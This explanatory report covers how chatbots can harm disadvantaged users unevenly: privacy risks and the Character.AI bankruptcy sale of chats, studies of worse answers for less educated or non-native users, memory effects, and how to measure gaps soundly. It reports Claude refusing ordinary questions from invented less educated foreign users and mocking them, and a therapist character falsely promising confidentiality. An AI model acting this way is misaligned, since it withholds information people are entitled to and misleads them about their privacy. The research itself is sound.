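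Inferring a trait from people's chats can also hurt those who do not have it. In an invented example, suppose someone uses a tool to search the chats of a million people for undocumented migrants, who make up 3% of the group. The tool correctly flags 85% of the undocumented migrants but wrongly flags 5% of everyone else. It would flag 25,500 undocumented migrants and 48,500 other people, so about two thirds of the flags would be mistakes. Many of the mistakes would probably fall on legal immigrants, whose conversations about visas and relatives abroad look most like those of undocumented migrants.

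### Students' data

Students may use a chatbot because their school chose it, which leaves them little say over their data. In March 2024 the Los Angeles school district launched Ed, a chatbot built by the start-up AllHere to advise students and parents. AllHere ran out of money within months. A former senior engineer at the company then told the education news site The 74 that Ed had sent students' personal information to outside companies that did not need it and processed it on servers abroad, contrary to the district's rules. The district took the chatbot offline. The engineer described careless handling of the data but did not establish that anyone misused it.

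A much larger loss came from PowerSchool, whose ordinary, non-chatbot software stores school records. In December 2024 a hacker broke into its systems and claimed to have taken data on about 62 million students. Schools therefore had a serious privacy problem before they adopted chatbots, though a record of grades and addresses is less intimate than a year of conversations with a chatbot.

A student's protection can also depend on which account they use. Anthropic's 2025 change covers personal accounts but not Claude for Education, the version it sells to institutions. A student whose university pays for that version has better default protection than one who does the same homework on a free account. Google trains on the chats of users aged 13 to 18 only if they opt in, according to *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, which points out that children cannot legally consent to such training.

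### The sale of Character.AI's chats

Character Technologies, whose app Character.AI lets users create the characters they talk to, filed for bankruptcy in Delaware on 12 October 2026, after families of young users sued it. Chief executive Colin Adams cited legal costs, difficulty making a profit and investors' worries about litigation, according to KQED's *Your Chatbot Just Went Bankrupt. What Happens Now to Your User Data?* (2026). Disney offered $20 million to license some of the technology, but the offer excluded users' data.

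In *An Update on Character.ai* (2026), the company said it hoped to sell the platform as a working service and planned to close it if no suitable bid came. It told users that its privacy policy still protected their information and that they could delete their accounts or export their data.

American bankruptcy law restricts the sale of personal information when a company's privacy policy forbids passing it on. A court must review any sale that does not comply with the policy, with advice from an independent privacy ombudsman. The wording of Character.AI's policy therefore mattered. It included the sentence "we do not sell personal information for monetary consideration", but it also allowed the company to transfer personal information if the business was sold. The Justice Department's bankruptcy office called the policy "ambiguous" and noted that the company had updated it on 1 July, when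 it was already looking for a buyer.

The company argued that the policy permitted the transfer. On 30 October the judge encouraged the company to consider an ombudsman but did not require one, according to *Character.AI's bankruptcy sale and the handling of user chats* (2026). The bankruptcy office appointed one on 18 November, less than two weeks before the auction.

By then Character.AI had an opening bidder for the platform. On 14 November it selected Smirks and Pangs Acquisition LLC, which had been formed the day before. The bidder offered $10 million in cash and agreed to take on some of Character.AI's liabilities. Under the proposed contract, the chats would move without users' further consent, and Character.AI's privacy promises would end once the deal closed (Rijo (2026), in *Character.ai's $10m sale hinges on moving chats without further consent*).

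The company asked the court to keep the bidder's financial backer secret, arguing that disclosure could expose the backer's investment strategy and weaken its ability to compete (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*). The judge approved the opening bid only on condition that the company name the backer, a New York investment firm called Octave Advisors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*).

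The attorneys general of 41 states and the District of Columbia objected to the planned sale. According to the Illinois Attorney General's *Attorney General Raoul Challenges Plan to Auction Off Character.AI Users’ Private Chats* (2026), it covered more than 21 million US accounts, including more than 2.1 million registered to minors. Each chat came with the user's profile and IP address, which can indicate roughly where someone is. If the company had flagged the user, the chat also came with a risk score. Some chats were sexual conversations between characters and children. In others, users had told "therapist" and "physician" characters about self-harm and eating disorders.

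Character.AI had about 12 million monthly users worldwide, so many of the 21 million American accounts must belong to people who no longer use the app regularly. These people would be among the least likely to see a notice about the sale or delete their chats in time.

Character.ai announced on 2 December that Smirks and Pangs had won the auction with a bid of more than $32 million in cash and other consideration (*Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026)). The News International reported in *Character.ai sells app and ongoing business* (2026) that cash made up $24.7 million of the bid. Some of the terms the states had criticized had changed.

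| Objection in November | Position after the auction | Still unresolved |
|---|---|---|
| The sale included children's chats | Accounts of under-18s, and their data, will not transfer | Chats that adults wrote as children, and children who registered as adults |
| The bidder's contract named no investors | The company has named Octave Advisors as its backer | Whether the buyer could later pass the data to a new owner |
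| The buyer need not follow the old privacy policy or honour deletion requests | The buyer is "committed" to high privacy standards | Whether the court will make this binding |

The company's main defence is that this is "not a sale of user data to a data buyer". Smirks and Pangs intends to keep the platform running, and users' chats and characters will move with it so that users can carry on as before. This benefits people who value their characters and would lose them if the platform closed. The defence would be stronger if the contract limited the buyer to using the data for that purpose. Saubestre told Smalley that a buyer would be bound by the old policy unless users agreed to a change, but the states read the November contract as imposing no such duty.

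Leaving out the children's accounts also doesn't remove what the models may have learned from them. In *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*, Jones (2026) points out that the company trained its models on users' conversations and that the sale includes those models. He wants the court to pause the sale until someone has reviewed the records of where the training data came from. A stronger remedy has a precedent in the Federal Trade Commission's 2022 case against WW International, formerly Weight Watchers, which had to destroy models built with data it had collected from children under 13 through a diet app. Destroying Character.AI's models would protect children more fully than deleting chats, but it could also leave the remaining users with nothing to return to.

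The court was due to consider the sale on 7 and 8 December, and the company expected to complete it around the end of the month. A bid of $32 million comes to about $1.70 per US account, excluding the 2.1 million accounts registered to minors, and that price also includes the brand, the apps and the models.

### A confession to a "therapist"

The company's defence and the states' objection rest on different ideas of privacy. If privacy means control over one's data, a user who accepted the policy gave up some of that control. In *Privacy as Contextual Integrity* (2004), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argues that every social setting has norms about who may pass on what information, to whom and on what terms. On her account, people lose privacy when information moves in a way that breaks the norms of the setting in which they gave it. For instance, a patient expects a doctor to discuss a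 diagnosis with a specialist, but not with the patient's employer.

Suppose a 19-year-old tells a "therapist" character on Character.AI that she has been cutting herself. In therapy, she would be telling one professional, who must keep it confidential except in cases such as serious danger. On Character.AI, her words go to a company, which may train a model on them, attach a risk score to them and later sell them with the business. She can lose her privacy even if she agreed to all of this in the policy, because people do not expect a company to use or sell what they say in therapy.

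A company whose chatbots invite users to rely on the privacy norms of therapy has a weak case for being held to the looser norms of entertainment apps, even if the characters are fictional and the platform is described as entertainment. When consumer groups tested a therapist character, its replies included "Your privacy is my top priority" and a promise that anything shared would stay between it and the user, Jones reports. According to the Justice Department's filing, a chatbot also described itself to a user as a "safe, confidential space".

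On Nissenbaum's account, a new flow of information can be justified if it serves the purposes of the setting better than the old one did. Passing a suicidal message to a trained crisis worker breaks confidentiality, but it serves the purpose of therapy, which is to help the client. Moving chats to a new operator so that users can continue their conversations is harder to judge, while selling the chats to an advertiser would be easy to condemn. The account is less helpful when people disagree about which setting they are in, as they often do with companion chatbots.

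It also treats a breach of confidence as wrong even if nobody suffers further loss. Who is hurt most depends on what other people could do with the information.

### The same leak, at different prices

Researchers lack direct measurements of how the harm from a chatbot leak varies between groups. Leaks of other records provide better evidence, and the clearest case is Vastaamo, a Finnish chain of psychotherapy clinics. A hacker stole the notes of about 33,000 patients and, in October 2020, began emailing patients individually, demanding around €200 each to keep their notes private. He also published some of the records. A court convicted him in 2024. The case shows that criminals will use therapy notes for blackmail, and a chat log can contain much the same material in the user's own words.

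People seeking stigmatised care may face legal danger if their messages are exposed. In 2022, police in Nebraska obtained Facebook messages in which a mother and her 17-year-old daughter discussed abortion pills. Both later pleaded guilty to criminal charges and went to jail or prison. Similar messages to a chatbot would be just as readable. Someone asking about HIV or addiction may be in more danger from an employer or relative who finds out. It is unknown how often a chatbot leak would lead to either kind of harm.

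Undocumented migrants risk detention or deportation if immigration officials learn their status. Escher and colleagues found that some models prompted users for their deportation history. They did not measure whether officials obtain the answers, but this is plausible. In April 2025 the US tax authority, which had long encouraged undocumented workers to file returns, agreed to share some taxpayers' information with immigration enforcement. The agreement covered tax data, but it shows how information given for one purpose can reach immigration officials.

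An abuse survivor may face the greatest danger from someone at home. A partner who knows her passcode can open the chat history and read her plan to leave, without any breach or court order. If a large leak included location data, a former partner could also use it to find her. These dangers follow from how abusers already monitor phones, but nobody knows how often they have involved chatbots. Deleting chats is sensible for many survivors, though some may need them as evidence in court.

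Teenagers have had less time to learn what is safe to share, and a leaked conversation can follow them for longer. A 15-year-old who asks a character about being gay may fear exposure to classmates, or to parents who control where he lives. The number of minors' accounts in the original Character.AI sale is a measurement of exposure, and it is probably too low because children can give a false age. The effect on their later lives is a prediction. (Checking users' ages more strictly has a privacy cost of its own.)

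People who use a chatbot because they can't afford a therapist or a lawyer aren't protected by a professional's duty of confidentiality and depend instead on a privacy policy that the company can rewrite. Pew found that poorer Americans use chatbots less, which suggests that as a group they may have fewer conversations that could leak. But those who do confide in a chatbot have less money to change their phone number, move house or hire a lawyer after a leak.

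Privacy advocates worry that bankruptcy will make these losses more common. Calli Schroeder of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, quoted in EPIC's *AI Weekly*, described bankruptcy as a way for companies to escape their privacy obligations without penalty. The genetic-testing company 23andMe, which went bankrupt in March 2025, is a partial counterexample, because its buyer agreed to keep the existing privacy policy and let customers delete their data. Saubestre suggests a stricter rule that would require customers to opt in before a seller could transfer their data. This would protect people who had forgotten they had an account, but a buyer would pay less for a platform missing most of its chats.

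## Do chatbots give worse answers to disadvantaged users?

Some chatbots have given less accurate answers to users who seemed poorly educated or not fluent in English. Most of the evidence of such unequal treatment comes from tests with invented users. The problem was severe in one leading model from 2024. Tests of newer models have had mixed results, and few covered education or fluency in English, where the early results were worst.

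### An experiment with invented biographies

In *LLM Targeted Underperformance Disproportionately Impacts Vulnerable Users*, Poole-Dayan, Roy and Kabbara (2024) gave three models multiple-choice questions, each preceded by a short biography of the user. They presented the work at the AAAI conference in January 2026, but the models (GPT-4, Claude 3 Opus and a small version of Llama 3) date from 2024. They took 817 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and 1,000 from SciQ, a set of science exam questions.

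The biographies described different users, but the correct answers were the same for all of them. One user was Sharon Williams, a neuroscientist from Boston. Another was Jimmy, from a small town in Texas, who "didn't get much schoolin'". A third was Alexei, who comes from a Russian village, has little education and writes broken English.

On TruthfulQA, all three models were significantly less accurate for less educated users and for non-native speakers than when they were given no user biography. On SciQ, the drop was clear only for Claude. Accuracy fell most for users who were both less educated and non-native speakers.

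In a further test, the researchers used closely matched biographies that differed only in education and country. The table shows the share of SciQ questions each model answered correctly.

| User | GPT-4 | Claude 3 Opus | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No biography | 96.2% | 95.6% | 88.7% |
| American, highly educated | 95.4% | 94.1% | 67.4% |
| Iranian, highly educated | 96.0% | 94.8% | 77.0% |
| American, less educated | 96.2% | 91.7% | 74.3% |
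| Iranian, less educated | 95.4% | 69.3% | 66.0% |

GPT-4 did about equally well for everyone. Claude's score fell 26 percentage points for the less educated Iranian, although neither trait alone lowered it by more than four. Llama 3 did worse with any biography, and worse for the highly educated American than for the less educated one. Its drop looks more like distraction by irrelevant details than a penalty for disadvantaged users.

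*When Who You Are Can Change the Code You Get* (2026) found similar results in programming. A model solved 67.58% of 1,055 problems when the request mentioned no identity. Adding any of 18 demographic identities lowered that score by 0.19 to 3.60 percentage points.

Claude also refused to answer 10.9% of questions from less educated foreign users, compared with 3.61% of questions without a biography. The rate was 3.01% for less educated Americans and 3.77% for highly educated foreigners. GPT-4 and Llama 3 refused less educated foreign users no more often than they refused questions without a biography. Refusals counted against accuracy, so they account for part of Claude's drop.

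When a user from a Russian village asked on what day of the cycle ovulation usually occurs, Claude replied that the question was unrelated to fishing, cars and folk music. It refused to answer some less educated users from Iran or Russia about nuclear power, drugs and the 9/11 attacks, though it answered the same questions for other people. Poole-Dayan and colleagues judged 43.7% of its refusals to less educated users to be condescending, patronising or mocking, compared with less than 1% of its refusals to highly educated users. Such replies deny people information and also cause representational harm.

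These results are a poor guide to what chatbots do today. The models are old, and a language model wrote most of the biographies, which the researchers acknowledge may exaggerate stereotypes. Few people introduce themselves with a biography like Alexei's before asking a question. When the researchers instead adapted real web pages of doctoral students, GPT-4 and Llama 3 showed essentially no differences by country. Claude still did worse for Iranians, but on TruthfulQA it did better for Chinese users than it did with no biography.

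### What newer tests found

No one seems to have published a repeat of this experiment on the leading models of 2026. The closest study is *Dialect vs Demographics* (Haq and Saldías, 2026), which asked two small open models, Gemma 3 and Qwen3-VL, to complete sentences taken from Wikipedia. In some requests, the user claimed to be a Black, white or Singaporean sales executive. In others, the user stated no identity but wrote the instruction in African American Vernacular English, Singapore English or standard English.

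Qwen never refused, but Gemma was 7.5 percentage points more likely to refuse a user who claimed to be Black than one who claimed to be white. The difference almost disappeared when the user wrote in African American English instead of stating a race. Haq and Saldías conclude that stating an identity triggers safety filters that dialect does not.

The paper's own counts suggest a less dramatic explanation. About 98% of the refusals were evasions, such as asking the user for the full prompt, so the model may simply have failed to interpret an unfinished sentence. Including any biography also made more difference than which group it named. The plain request with no biography drew 95 evasions, compared with 630 for the Black biography and 848 for the white and Singaporean ones together.

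*Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal et al., 2026) tested models, including a more capable one, GPT-5.2, with 14.8 million requests for advice on health, salaries and the law. Black and white users got much the same answers on average when a name or an earlier chat signalled their race. The gaps were larger when the request stated the user's race or used dialect, but they did not consistently favour one group. In GPT-5.2's legal advice, some signals of race led to more favourable answers for Black users and others to less favourable ones.

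Stating a user's identity outright may make unequal treatment look more common than it is. *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results* (Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues, 2026) compared six ways of signalling age, gender or race to seven models. Stating the trait in the user's message produced significant differences in 20 of 24 comparisons, while real chat histories produced them in nine. Nine is still far more than expected by chance, which would produce fewer than one at the study's strict significance threshold.

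In *First-Person Fairness in Chatbots*, Eloundou, Beutel and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI replayed real users' first messages to ChatGPT with different names attached. They found no significant difference in the quality of answers by the gender or race the name suggested. A harmful gender stereotype appeared in fewer than 0.1% of pairs of answers. OpenAI was testing its own product, but it had access to real users' questions, which outside researchers mostly lack. It still includes a test of this kind in its safety report on GPT-5.6.

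All these results concern race, gender or age. A name is weak evidence of whether someone finished school, so the OpenAI study could not have detected the treatment that Alexei received. The ChatGPT Health test, which found no significant difference in medical advice by race, did not vary education or fluency either.

### Writing in a second language

Zhou, Lin and Jurgens (2026), in *Lost in Translation*, studied which features of non-native English lead to worse answers. They collected real Chinese-language chatbot requests for help with writing, such as emails, summaries and stories. A model translated each request into English at different skill levels, from 1 to 4, in content, organisation, vocabulary, grammar and mechanics (mainly spelling and punctuation). One low-level version began, "Your foreign friend want to introduce Chinese food to classmate". The researchers gave 5,000 of the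 resulting 190,911 variants to 34 open-weight models, which anyone can download, and had another model rate the answers from 1 to 5.

Raising a request by one level in a single skill improved the answer's rating by 0.04 to 0.14 points, with the largest effects for content and mechanics. These gains are small, but making a model ten times larger improved the rating by only about 0.21 points. On these estimates, a user two levels behind in the most influential skill would lose 0.28 points, more than a tenfold increase in model size would add.

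The models mostly did not copy users' spelling and grammar mistakes. But requests with weaker content, organisation or vocabulary got answers that were weaker in the same respects, in the three models that Zhou and colleagues checked for this. Someone who uses a chatbot to make up for limited English might therefore get an error-free email with weaker content and organisation than a fluent writer would get.

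Part of the gap may come from missing information. To produce requests with weak content, the researchers instructed the translating model to make the ideas vague or underdeveloped. People who checked 100 of the translations gave them 4.13 out of 5 for preserving the original meaning, so some details were probably lost. The model that rated the answers was given a full translation of the request, which the chatbot did not have, so an answer could lose marks for leaving out something that was missing from the chatbot's version.

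If missing details lead to worse answers, a chatbot can ask for them. Missing details are a less convincing explanation for the effect of writing mechanics, since a misspelled request usually contains the same information as a correctly spelled one. The study also used machine translations instead of learners' own writing and tested only the first reply, which a real user could go on to correct.

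### Dialects and less widely used languages

Fluent speakers of a dialect can also get different answers. Haq and Saldías describe earlier research by Hofmann and colleagues in which models described African Americans positively when a text mentioned race, but made negative judgements when only the dialect suggested it. In Haq and Saldías's own test, however, Gemma evaded fewer requests written in dialect than requests from users with a biography, and both models answered dialect requests more bluntly. For example, the models referred vaguely to a former congressman's "legal trouble" when a request in standard English included a Black or Singaporean identity, but mentioned that he had served time in prison when the request was in dialect. Haq and Saldías see this as a loss of protection from negative content, but the blunter answer is arguably better for a factual question.

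Differences between languages are better established. *Long-Tail Knowledge in Large Language Models* (2026), a survey of research, reports that models trained mostly on English make more errors and are less safe in languages such as Swahili and Burmese. Safeguards that work in English may therefore fail people who write in those languages. The survey also cites a test of everyday cultural knowledge in which models did well on questions about the United States but much worse on questions about Ethiopia asked in Amharic. The audit of voting answers found a large gap between English and Spanish, even though Spanish has far more speakers and online text than these other languages.

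### Why the answers might differ

The most obvious cause is the training data. Haq and Saldías cite an estimate that African American Language makes up between 0.007% and 0.18% of the documents in major collections, partly because filters for quality and toxicity remove a disproportionate amount of it. But the quantity of text doesn't explain everything. *Multilingual Large Language Models do not comprehend all natural languages* (2026) tested three models in 12 languages and found that none did best in English, which consistently trailed Spanish and Italian. One possible reason is that the way models split text into pieces suits some languages more than others.

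Human ratings may also contribute. Poole-Dayan and colleagues suggest that raters who know little about a subject reward answers that confirm what they already believe. A model trained on such ratings could learn to give less accurate answers to people who seem less educated. This is plausible, since raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, but the experiment did not test it. There is some evidence of a related problem in reward models, the programs that stand in for human raters during training. In research that Haq and Saldías cite, these models were on average 4% less accurate on texts in African American Language.

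Post-training can also reduce bias. Eloundou and colleagues found that harmful stereotypes were roughly three to 12 times less common after reinforcement learning, the stage in which developers reward a model for preferred answers. The same process could reduce stereotypes about women while making a model less truthful with people who seem uneducated, so the two effects need to be tested separately.

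A third explanation is that models guess users' identities from their writing. *Language Models Change Facts Based on the Way You Talk* (2025) found that advice on medicine, law, government benefits and salaries varied with how users wrote, and attributed this to the models' hidden guesses about users' identities. Tonneau and colleagues tested this by asking models to state the user's race. GPT-5.2 identified Black users in 99.3% of cases when the request stated their race, but in only 9.7% when they wrote in dialect and in under 2% when it had to infer their race from an earlier chat.

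Another model, OLMo 2, never identified a user as Black from dialect, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed the other two models' answers. A model's stated guess is imperfect evidence of what happens inside it, but this result suggests that wording can affect an answer directly, without any guess about the user. If so, telling a model to ignore race would not be enough to make it treat speakers of different dialects equally.

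Finally, a model may withhold an answer out of caution. Claude told one user that a question seemed "outside the scope of your life experiences in your small village" and that it did not want to mislead them. In MIT News' *Study*, Kabbara suggests that training may encourage models to withhold information from people they might otherwise misinform. Claude's refusals support this, because it gave other users the correct answers and sometimes cited the user's biography as its reason for refusing.

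Another possible explanation for some of the condescending replies is that Claude treated the user's biography as a character to play. When Alexei asked about investing, it answered as if it were a villager: "In my village, we do not worry about such complicated money matters". This would be just as insulting to a real Alexei, but the developer would need to fix how the model interprets information about users, since making it less cautious would not help.

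### What memory changes

Poole-Dayan and colleagues acknowledge that people don't normally put a biography before a question. But the memory features in ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude can supply personal details by storing facts from earlier conversations and using them in later ones. Sun, Zhan and colleagues (2026) say in *When Personalization Misleads* that such features are often on by default. If a user mentions leaving school at 14, a chatbot might attach that fact to their question about medicine a year later.

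In *The Personalization Trap* (Fang, Xu and colleagues, 2025), researchers at Amazon gave 15 models stored profiles of advantaged or disadvantaged users. The models then took a test about other people's emotions. In one question, a man called Kevin unexpectedly gets a promotion, and the correct answer is that he feels joy. The user's circumstances should not affect the correct answers, and the researchers removed nine questions where they might. The table shows the share of correct answers for four of the models.

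| Model | No profile | Advantaged user | Disadvantaged user |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 90.9% | 80.1% | 77.4% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 84.9% | 81.6% | 76.6% |
| Qwen3 4B | 72.7% | 74.8% | 75.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 63.6% | 58.7% | 65.6% |

Several of the stronger models did worse for disadvantaged users. But Claude's score fell about 11 points with an advantaged profile and about three more with a disadvantaged one, so most of the drop came from having a profile at all. Qwen3 4B showed no significant gap, and Qwen2.5 7B did better for disadvantaged users. Users with either kind of profile could get better answers to such questions by turning memory off.

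A chatbot's memory of a user can also reinforce the user's mistakes. Sun and colleagues found that models sometimes answered a question correctly without a user's history but, when given the history, gave a wrong answer that fitted it. They also ran a simulation in which larger models taught small models playing learners. The learners' accuracy was 10.5% lower on average when the teacher had access to the user's history. Because the learners were models, the size of the effect on real users is unknown. If the effect does occur in real users, it would be worst for those who start with more false beliefs and have nobody else to correct them.

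Deleting all memory would solve these problems, but it would also remove something that users value. In Sun and colleagues' tests, the same histories allowed models to answer personal questions that they otherwise got wrong. *How Does Personalized Memory Shape LLM Behavior?* (Feng, Gan and colleagues, 2026) instead proposes using a stored fact only if it is relevant to the request. This method fixed 80% of the bad cases the researchers had observed in a large commercial assistant.

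### When a different answer is a better one

Users often want a chatbot to adapt to them. Weeber and colleagues cite research showing that answers tailored to people's demographic traits can be more helpful. A person who struggles with written English may prefer short sentences, and someone who has told a chatbot about a nut allergy expects it to remember this when suggesting dinner. Problems arise when the model adapts based on a guess. Eloundou and colleagues found that ChatGPT might recommend an Asian restaurant to someone merely because their name sounded Asian.

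Sometimes even the substance of the answer should depend on the user. Weeber and colleagues point out that extreme tiredness and nausea may not be an emergency for most men but can be signs of a heart attack in women. A chatbot that gave both the same advice about those symptoms would pass a simple test of equal treatment but could put women at risk, and giving different advice could save a life. In Weeber's test, however, differences in advice were a fault, because doctors had confirmed that the right advice did not depend on who was asking. When the invented users stated their age, models advised older people to seek medical care over 10 percentage points more often than younger ones.

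## How is uneven impact measured, and when is the measurement sound?

Most researchers who study uneven impact measure something that comes before the harm, such as the accuracy of a chatbot's answers, or after it, such as complaints. They rarely observe the harm itself. A gap between groups in either measure may be real, but it may also come from how they ran the test or from chance.

### Five study designs

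| Design | What it can show | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Matched prompts that change one trait | Whether a model treats users differently | Whether real users reveal the trait in that way, and what they do with the answer |
| The same questions in several languages | Whether one language gets worse answers | How many people ask in each language, and how they would word the question |
| Randomised trials with real users | Whether a chatbot changes decisions or outcomes | Rare harms, and people who don't take part |
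| Conversation logs | What people ask and what they are told | What happened afterwards, and often who the user was |
| Incident reports and complaints | That a type of harm occurs, and how | How common it is, and the people who never reported it |

The most common error with matched prompts is to attribute every changed answer to the trait. In *Compared to What?*, Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) swapped the patient's gender in 919 medical exam questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer 14.9% of the time. When they only reworded a sentence, it changed its answer 14.1% of the time. They then revisited a published study of medical advice, comparing each change with a rewording that altered about as much of the text. Only 5 of 120 tests still showed an effect, and none of those involved gender.

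The stricter comparison can still detect bias. Yang and colleagues used it to show that changing a biography from male to female made models less likely to label the person a professor rather than a nurse. Rewording is also unlikely to explain the largest result of the biography experiment, in which Claude's score fell 26 percentage points for one kind of user and no more than four for closely matched users.

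Researchers who use names to signal race or sex can mistake the effect of one name for the effect of a group. In *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?* (2026), the only apparent pattern in the first of two studies seemed to come from a single name. The paper recommends using several names for each group.

Audits that compare languages can mislead if graders are stricter in one language than in another. De la Fuente and colleagues checked for this in their audit of voting answers by re-reading 300 answers side by side. But they picked the answers whose English and Spanish grades differed most, so the check could reveal gaps that the graders had exaggerated, not ones they had missed.

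A trial can measure the effect of offering a chatbot or the effect of using it, and people often confuse the two. *Directional AI Advice* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment covering more than 10,000 outpatient visits at a Chinese hospital, in which a random half of certain doctors' patients were offered a chatbot. Of those offered it, 17% used it, and they were more often young, male and employed. The offer lowered the share of patients who got a prescription by 4.6 percentage points, from 87%. If the offer had no effect on patients who didn't use the chatbot, it lowered the share among those who did by 4.6 ÷ 0.17, or about 27 points.

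A chatbot that affects all its users equally can still have an uneven impact if some groups use it more than others. If 25% of younger patients and 10% of older ones used it, and it lowered prescriptions by 27 points among users in both groups, offering it would lower prescriptions by 6.8 points among younger patients and 2.7 among older ones. Chen and colleagues do not claim that fewer prescriptions made patients better off, so even a trial that measures real outcomes can fail to measure harm.

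Simulated users failed to predict what real people would do in Bean's medical experiment, though they cost less than trial participants. *Lost in Simulation* (2026), which recruited speakers of different English dialects, also found simulated users to be unreliable substitutes for real ones.

Analysts of conversation logs often mistakenly treat each conversation as if it came from a different person. For *How People Use ChatGPT*, Roy Chowdhury and Garimella (2026) collected 202,590 conversations from 1,252 people in India, Nigeria, Brazil and Pakistan. The median participant supplied 60 conversations, but the average was 162 because some supplied far more. In such data, a few heavy users could create an apparent difference between two groups. Analysts can prevent this by calculating a result for each person and then comparing people.

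### Finding out who the users are

To measure a gap between groups, researchers need to know who belongs to each group. That often means collecting sensitive data, such as race, disability or immigration status. Storing these details with intimate conversations would make any leak more dangerous.

Companies sometimes guess users' demographics instead. According to Roy Chowdhury and Garimella, the main reports on chatbot use from OpenAI and Anthropic rely on such guesses. Wrong guesses tend to make gaps between groups look smaller. Suppose a chatbot fails 30% of the time for one group and 20% for another of equal size, and the company labels 80% of each group correctly. The measured failure rates would be 28% and 22%, so the gap would appear to be 6 points instead of 10.

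Eloundou and colleagues at OpenAI did not need to know users' traits for their name-swapping test. They removed personal details, had a language model compare the answers, and published only overall statistics and examples from public datasets. This protected users, but outsiders cannot reproduce the results without the private chats. The model's ratings also matched those of human raters less closely for race than for gender. Swapping names cannot capture differences in how groups write or what they ask about.

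Roy Chowdhury and Garimella asked people to donate their chats and report their age and gender. A program on each participant's device removed names and contact details before the upload. Consent makes this approach easier to defend, but it also affects who takes part. An undocumented migrant or an abuse survivor would have good reason to refuse. The participants did paid online work, and two thirds were men.

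### One gap, three numbers

Researchers can express the same gap between two groups in three ways. The percentage-point gap is one group's success rate minus the other's. The success ratio is the worse-served group's success rate divided by the better-served group's, and the failure ratio is the same calculation using failure rates. The table shows all three for the audit of voting answers, where 29% of English answers and 45% of Spanish ones were faulty or incomplete.

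| | English | Spanish | Gap | Success ratio | Failure ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All six models | 71% | 55% | 16 points | 0.77 | 1.55 |
| GPT-5.5 | 89.3% | 82% | 7.3 points | 0.92 | 1.69 |
| Muse Spark | 61.3% | 38% | 23.3 points | 0.62 | 1.60 |

The gap in points and the failure ratio can rank models differently. Muse Spark's gap is three times GPT-5.5's, but GPT-5.5 has the higher ratio because it fails so rarely in English that a modest number of extra failures in Spanish is a large proportional increase.

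GPT-5.5 can accurately be said to give "92% as many good answers" or "69% more faulty answers." A developer may prefer the first figure, the success ratio, because it makes the problem sound small, while an advocate may prefer the second, the failure ratio, because it makes the problem sound large. The choice can be made in good faith, since an advocate for voters has good reason to focus on failures that can lead people to lose their votes. The gap in points is the most useful measure for estimating total harm, because a 16-point gap means 160 extra faulty answers for every 1,000 questions.

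The failure ratio can rise even when a chatbot gets better for everyone. If developers cut failures to 2% in English and 4% in Spanish, the ratio would rise from 1.55 to 2, although the gap would shrink from 16 percentage points to two. The results also depend on how failure is defined. If only outdated or inaccurate answers count, the failure rates are 12% in English and 18% in Spanish. The failure ratio barely changes, at 1.5, but the success ratio rises from 0.77 to 0.93. Readers can calculate whichever measure they need if a study publishes both groups' rates and its definition of failure.

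### Could the gap be chance?

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, explains how to apply standard statistics to tests of language models. If *p* is a group's success rate and *n* is its number of answers, the margin of error for the gap between two groups is:

1.96 × √( *p*₁(1 − *p*₁)/*n*₁ + *p*₂(1 − *p*₂)/*n*₂ )

If researchers repeated the study many times, the measured gap plus or minus this margin would contain the true gap about 95% of the time.

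With 900 answers in each language, the overall gap is 16 points, give or take about 4.4, so chance is a poor explanation for it. For GPT-5.5 alone, with 150 answers in each language, the gap is 7.3 points, give or take about 7.9. That range includes both zero and a gap of 15 points, so by this calculation the audit doesn't show whether GPT-5.5 is worse in Spanish or equally good in both languages.

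This formula is meant for two separate sets of questions, but de la Fuente and colleagues asked the same questions in both languages. A paired test makes better use of the data by comparing each English answer with its Spanish counterpart. The test depends on the questions that GPT-5.5 got right in only one language, because the others don't show which language it handles better.

GPT-5.5 gave 134 complete answers in English and 123 in Spanish, a gap of 11 answers, or 7.3 percentage points. If only the English answer was complete in 15 pairs and only the Spanish answer in four, the margin of error would shrink to about 5.6 points and the gap would be statistically significant. If the numbers were 24 and 13, the margin would stay at about 7.9 points and the gap would not be significant. De la Fuente and colleagues offer their full data to other researchers on request, so someone could count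 these pairs and run the test.

The margin of 4.4 points also assumes that the 900 answers in each language are independent, but they aren't, because they come from 150 questions, each put to six models. When five models repeat the same outdated Arizona deadline, that is closer to one mistake than to five. In the extreme case, where all six models always succeeded or failed together, the 900 answers would give only as much information as 150 independent ones. The margin would then grow to about 10.8 points, still smaller than the 16-point gap. Seven of the 15 questions for each state were also standard across all ten states, which links the answers further.

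Miller found that allowing for such links nearly doubled the margin of error on a set of maths problems translated into several languages and tripled it on a reading test.

Each model answered each question only once per language. A single run is weak evidence about any particular question because it can't separate a lasting weakness in Spanish from bad luck on one attempt. Repeating the questions reduces the margin of error, but only up to a point. In one of Miller's examples, asking everything twice would shrink the margin by about 18%, and no number of repeats could shrink it by more than 42%. Counting 150 questions asked ten times as 1,500 independent answers would make the margin much too small.

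Grading adds uncertainty, especially when a language model does it, because the scores depend on which model grades and how the researchers word its instructions. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) found that conventional standard errors in two applications were 53% to 70% smaller than ones that included this uncertainty.

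### Small groups and false alarms

Some gaps appear mainly among people with a particular combination of traits, as Claude's did in the biography experiment among users who were both foreign and less educated. Researchers call these intersectional groups. They can invent as many test users as they like for each group, but in studies of real people they quickly run out of participants who have every trait in the combination.

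Roy Chowdhury and Garimella's data includes 29,451 conversations from Pakistan, but only 50 of the participants there were women. If those women had the same age profile as the rest of the Pakistani sample, only about eight were 36 or older. Even with 30 people, a success rate of 70% has a margin of error of about 16 percentage points.

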